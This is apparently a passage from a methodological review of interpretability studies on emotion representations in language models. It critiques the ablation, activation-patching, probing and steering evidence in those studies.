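When the changes were the same size, removing emotion reduced accuracy three to four times as much as removing random directions. But the last row does not measure how much the models depend on emotion. Because the squared size of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed, matching the random directions meant removing only about 41% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 21% in the larger, which left most of the information in place. Removing the whole component comes closer to testing whether the models need this information, but that test lacks a fair control. A good control would remove directions for topic or writing style that make up as much of the hidden state as emotion does.

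The equal-size effect was smaller for film reviews, an extra loss of about 0.6 points compared with random directions, and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The emotion directions also contained more than half of the squared length of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets. The results therefore can't show whether the model uses emotion or general positive or negative sentiment, and Khan and colleagues don't claim that they can.

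### Patching one story into another

Tak and colleagues used activation patching on texts whose emotion the model had named correctly. They copied hidden states at the answer position from one text into the same position in another text with a different emotion. They counted a patch as successful if the model then named the first text's emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, patching the early layers had no effect, but from layer 10 of 16 it usually succeeded.

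Success in the last layers is unsurprising, because a patch there can simply copy the answer. Tak and colleagues also patched only the output of the attention step, which worked mainly in layers 9 to 11. This result is more informative, because it suggests where the model brings information about the emotion to the answer position.

Keeman's result in the instruction-tuned version of the same model is consistent with this. Switching off attention in layer 9 lowered accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the stories without them. But switching off attention removes everything the attention step carries, not only emotion. Repeating the test with a question about each story's setting would show whether the damage was specific to emotion.

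Keeman also patched hidden states from texts with emotion words into stories without them. The patch succeeded in all 17 pairs with different emotions, such as rage and grief, and 75% to 87.5% of the time when the emotions were the same. Keeman concludes that the patch carries only the signal that a text is emotionally significant, and that the model then determines the particular emotion from the target story.

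This reading conflicts with Keeman's definition of success, which is that the model's prediction "shifts toward the source emotion". Suppose the source is about rage and the target about grief:

| What the patch carries | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The source's particular emotion | The prediction moves towards rage |
| Only emotional significance | The model names grief, perhaps more reliably than before |

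Only the first result counts as a success under the stated definition, so 17 successes out of 17 would be evidence that the patch carried the source's emotion, as in Tak and colleagues' experiment. Keeman's conclusion would make sense only if success meant naming the target's emotion, but the paper defines it differently.

Even under that other definition, the evidence would be incomplete, because Keeman does not report how often the model named the target's emotion without a patch. We would also need to test a patch from a neutral text. If emotional significance is what helps, a neutral source should help less than an emotional one.

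The difference between the two success rates is also weak evidence. There were only eight same-emotion pairs, so the 87.5% rate reflects a single failure. One failure placed at random among all 25 pairs would fall in that group 32% of the time. The definition of success may also explain the difference, because a prediction that is already correct has little room to move further towards the same emotion.

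Patching a whole hidden state copies everything in it, so it isolates emotional significance poorly. A more direct test would change only the direction that Keeman's probe uses to distinguish emotional stories from neutral ones. If the model then labeled grief stories more accurately without becoming more likely to output "rage", that would support the two-mechanism account.

The meaning of a patching result also depends on which output researchers score. Liang and colleagues disrupted their models' input, restored the original hidden states at one layer, and recovered many of the probe's original predictions. Because these were not the models' own answers, the experiment tested which hidden states the probe depends on and leaves open what the models use.

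### Whether one kind of evidence can replace another

A label that accounts for much of the variance in a model's representations must be linearly decodable, so a strong geometric result can replace a probe. Testing whether the model uses that information still requires an intervention, because a feature's share of the variance isn't a reliable measure of its effect on the output. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, two features had equal control over the output but accounted for very different shares of the variance.

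A probe can find faint features that a geometric test would miss, which makes it useful for choosing what to change in an intervention. It can't replace the geometric test or the intervention.

Interventions can't replace probes or geometric analysis. Adding a vector may change a model's output even if the model's representations of ordinary texts hardly differ along it, so successful steering doesn't show that the model normally encodes emotion in that direction. It also doesn't show how far apart the representations of emotional texts are.

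Interventions also require other methods to identify which features to change. Lampinen and colleagues point out that these methods usually favour strong signals, so an experiment can confirm that one feature matters and still miss others. A strong intervention may also mask other features that normally contribute to the same answer. For example, if steering with a pleasantness vector controls a model's choices, finer distinctions between emotions may still influence those choices without steering.
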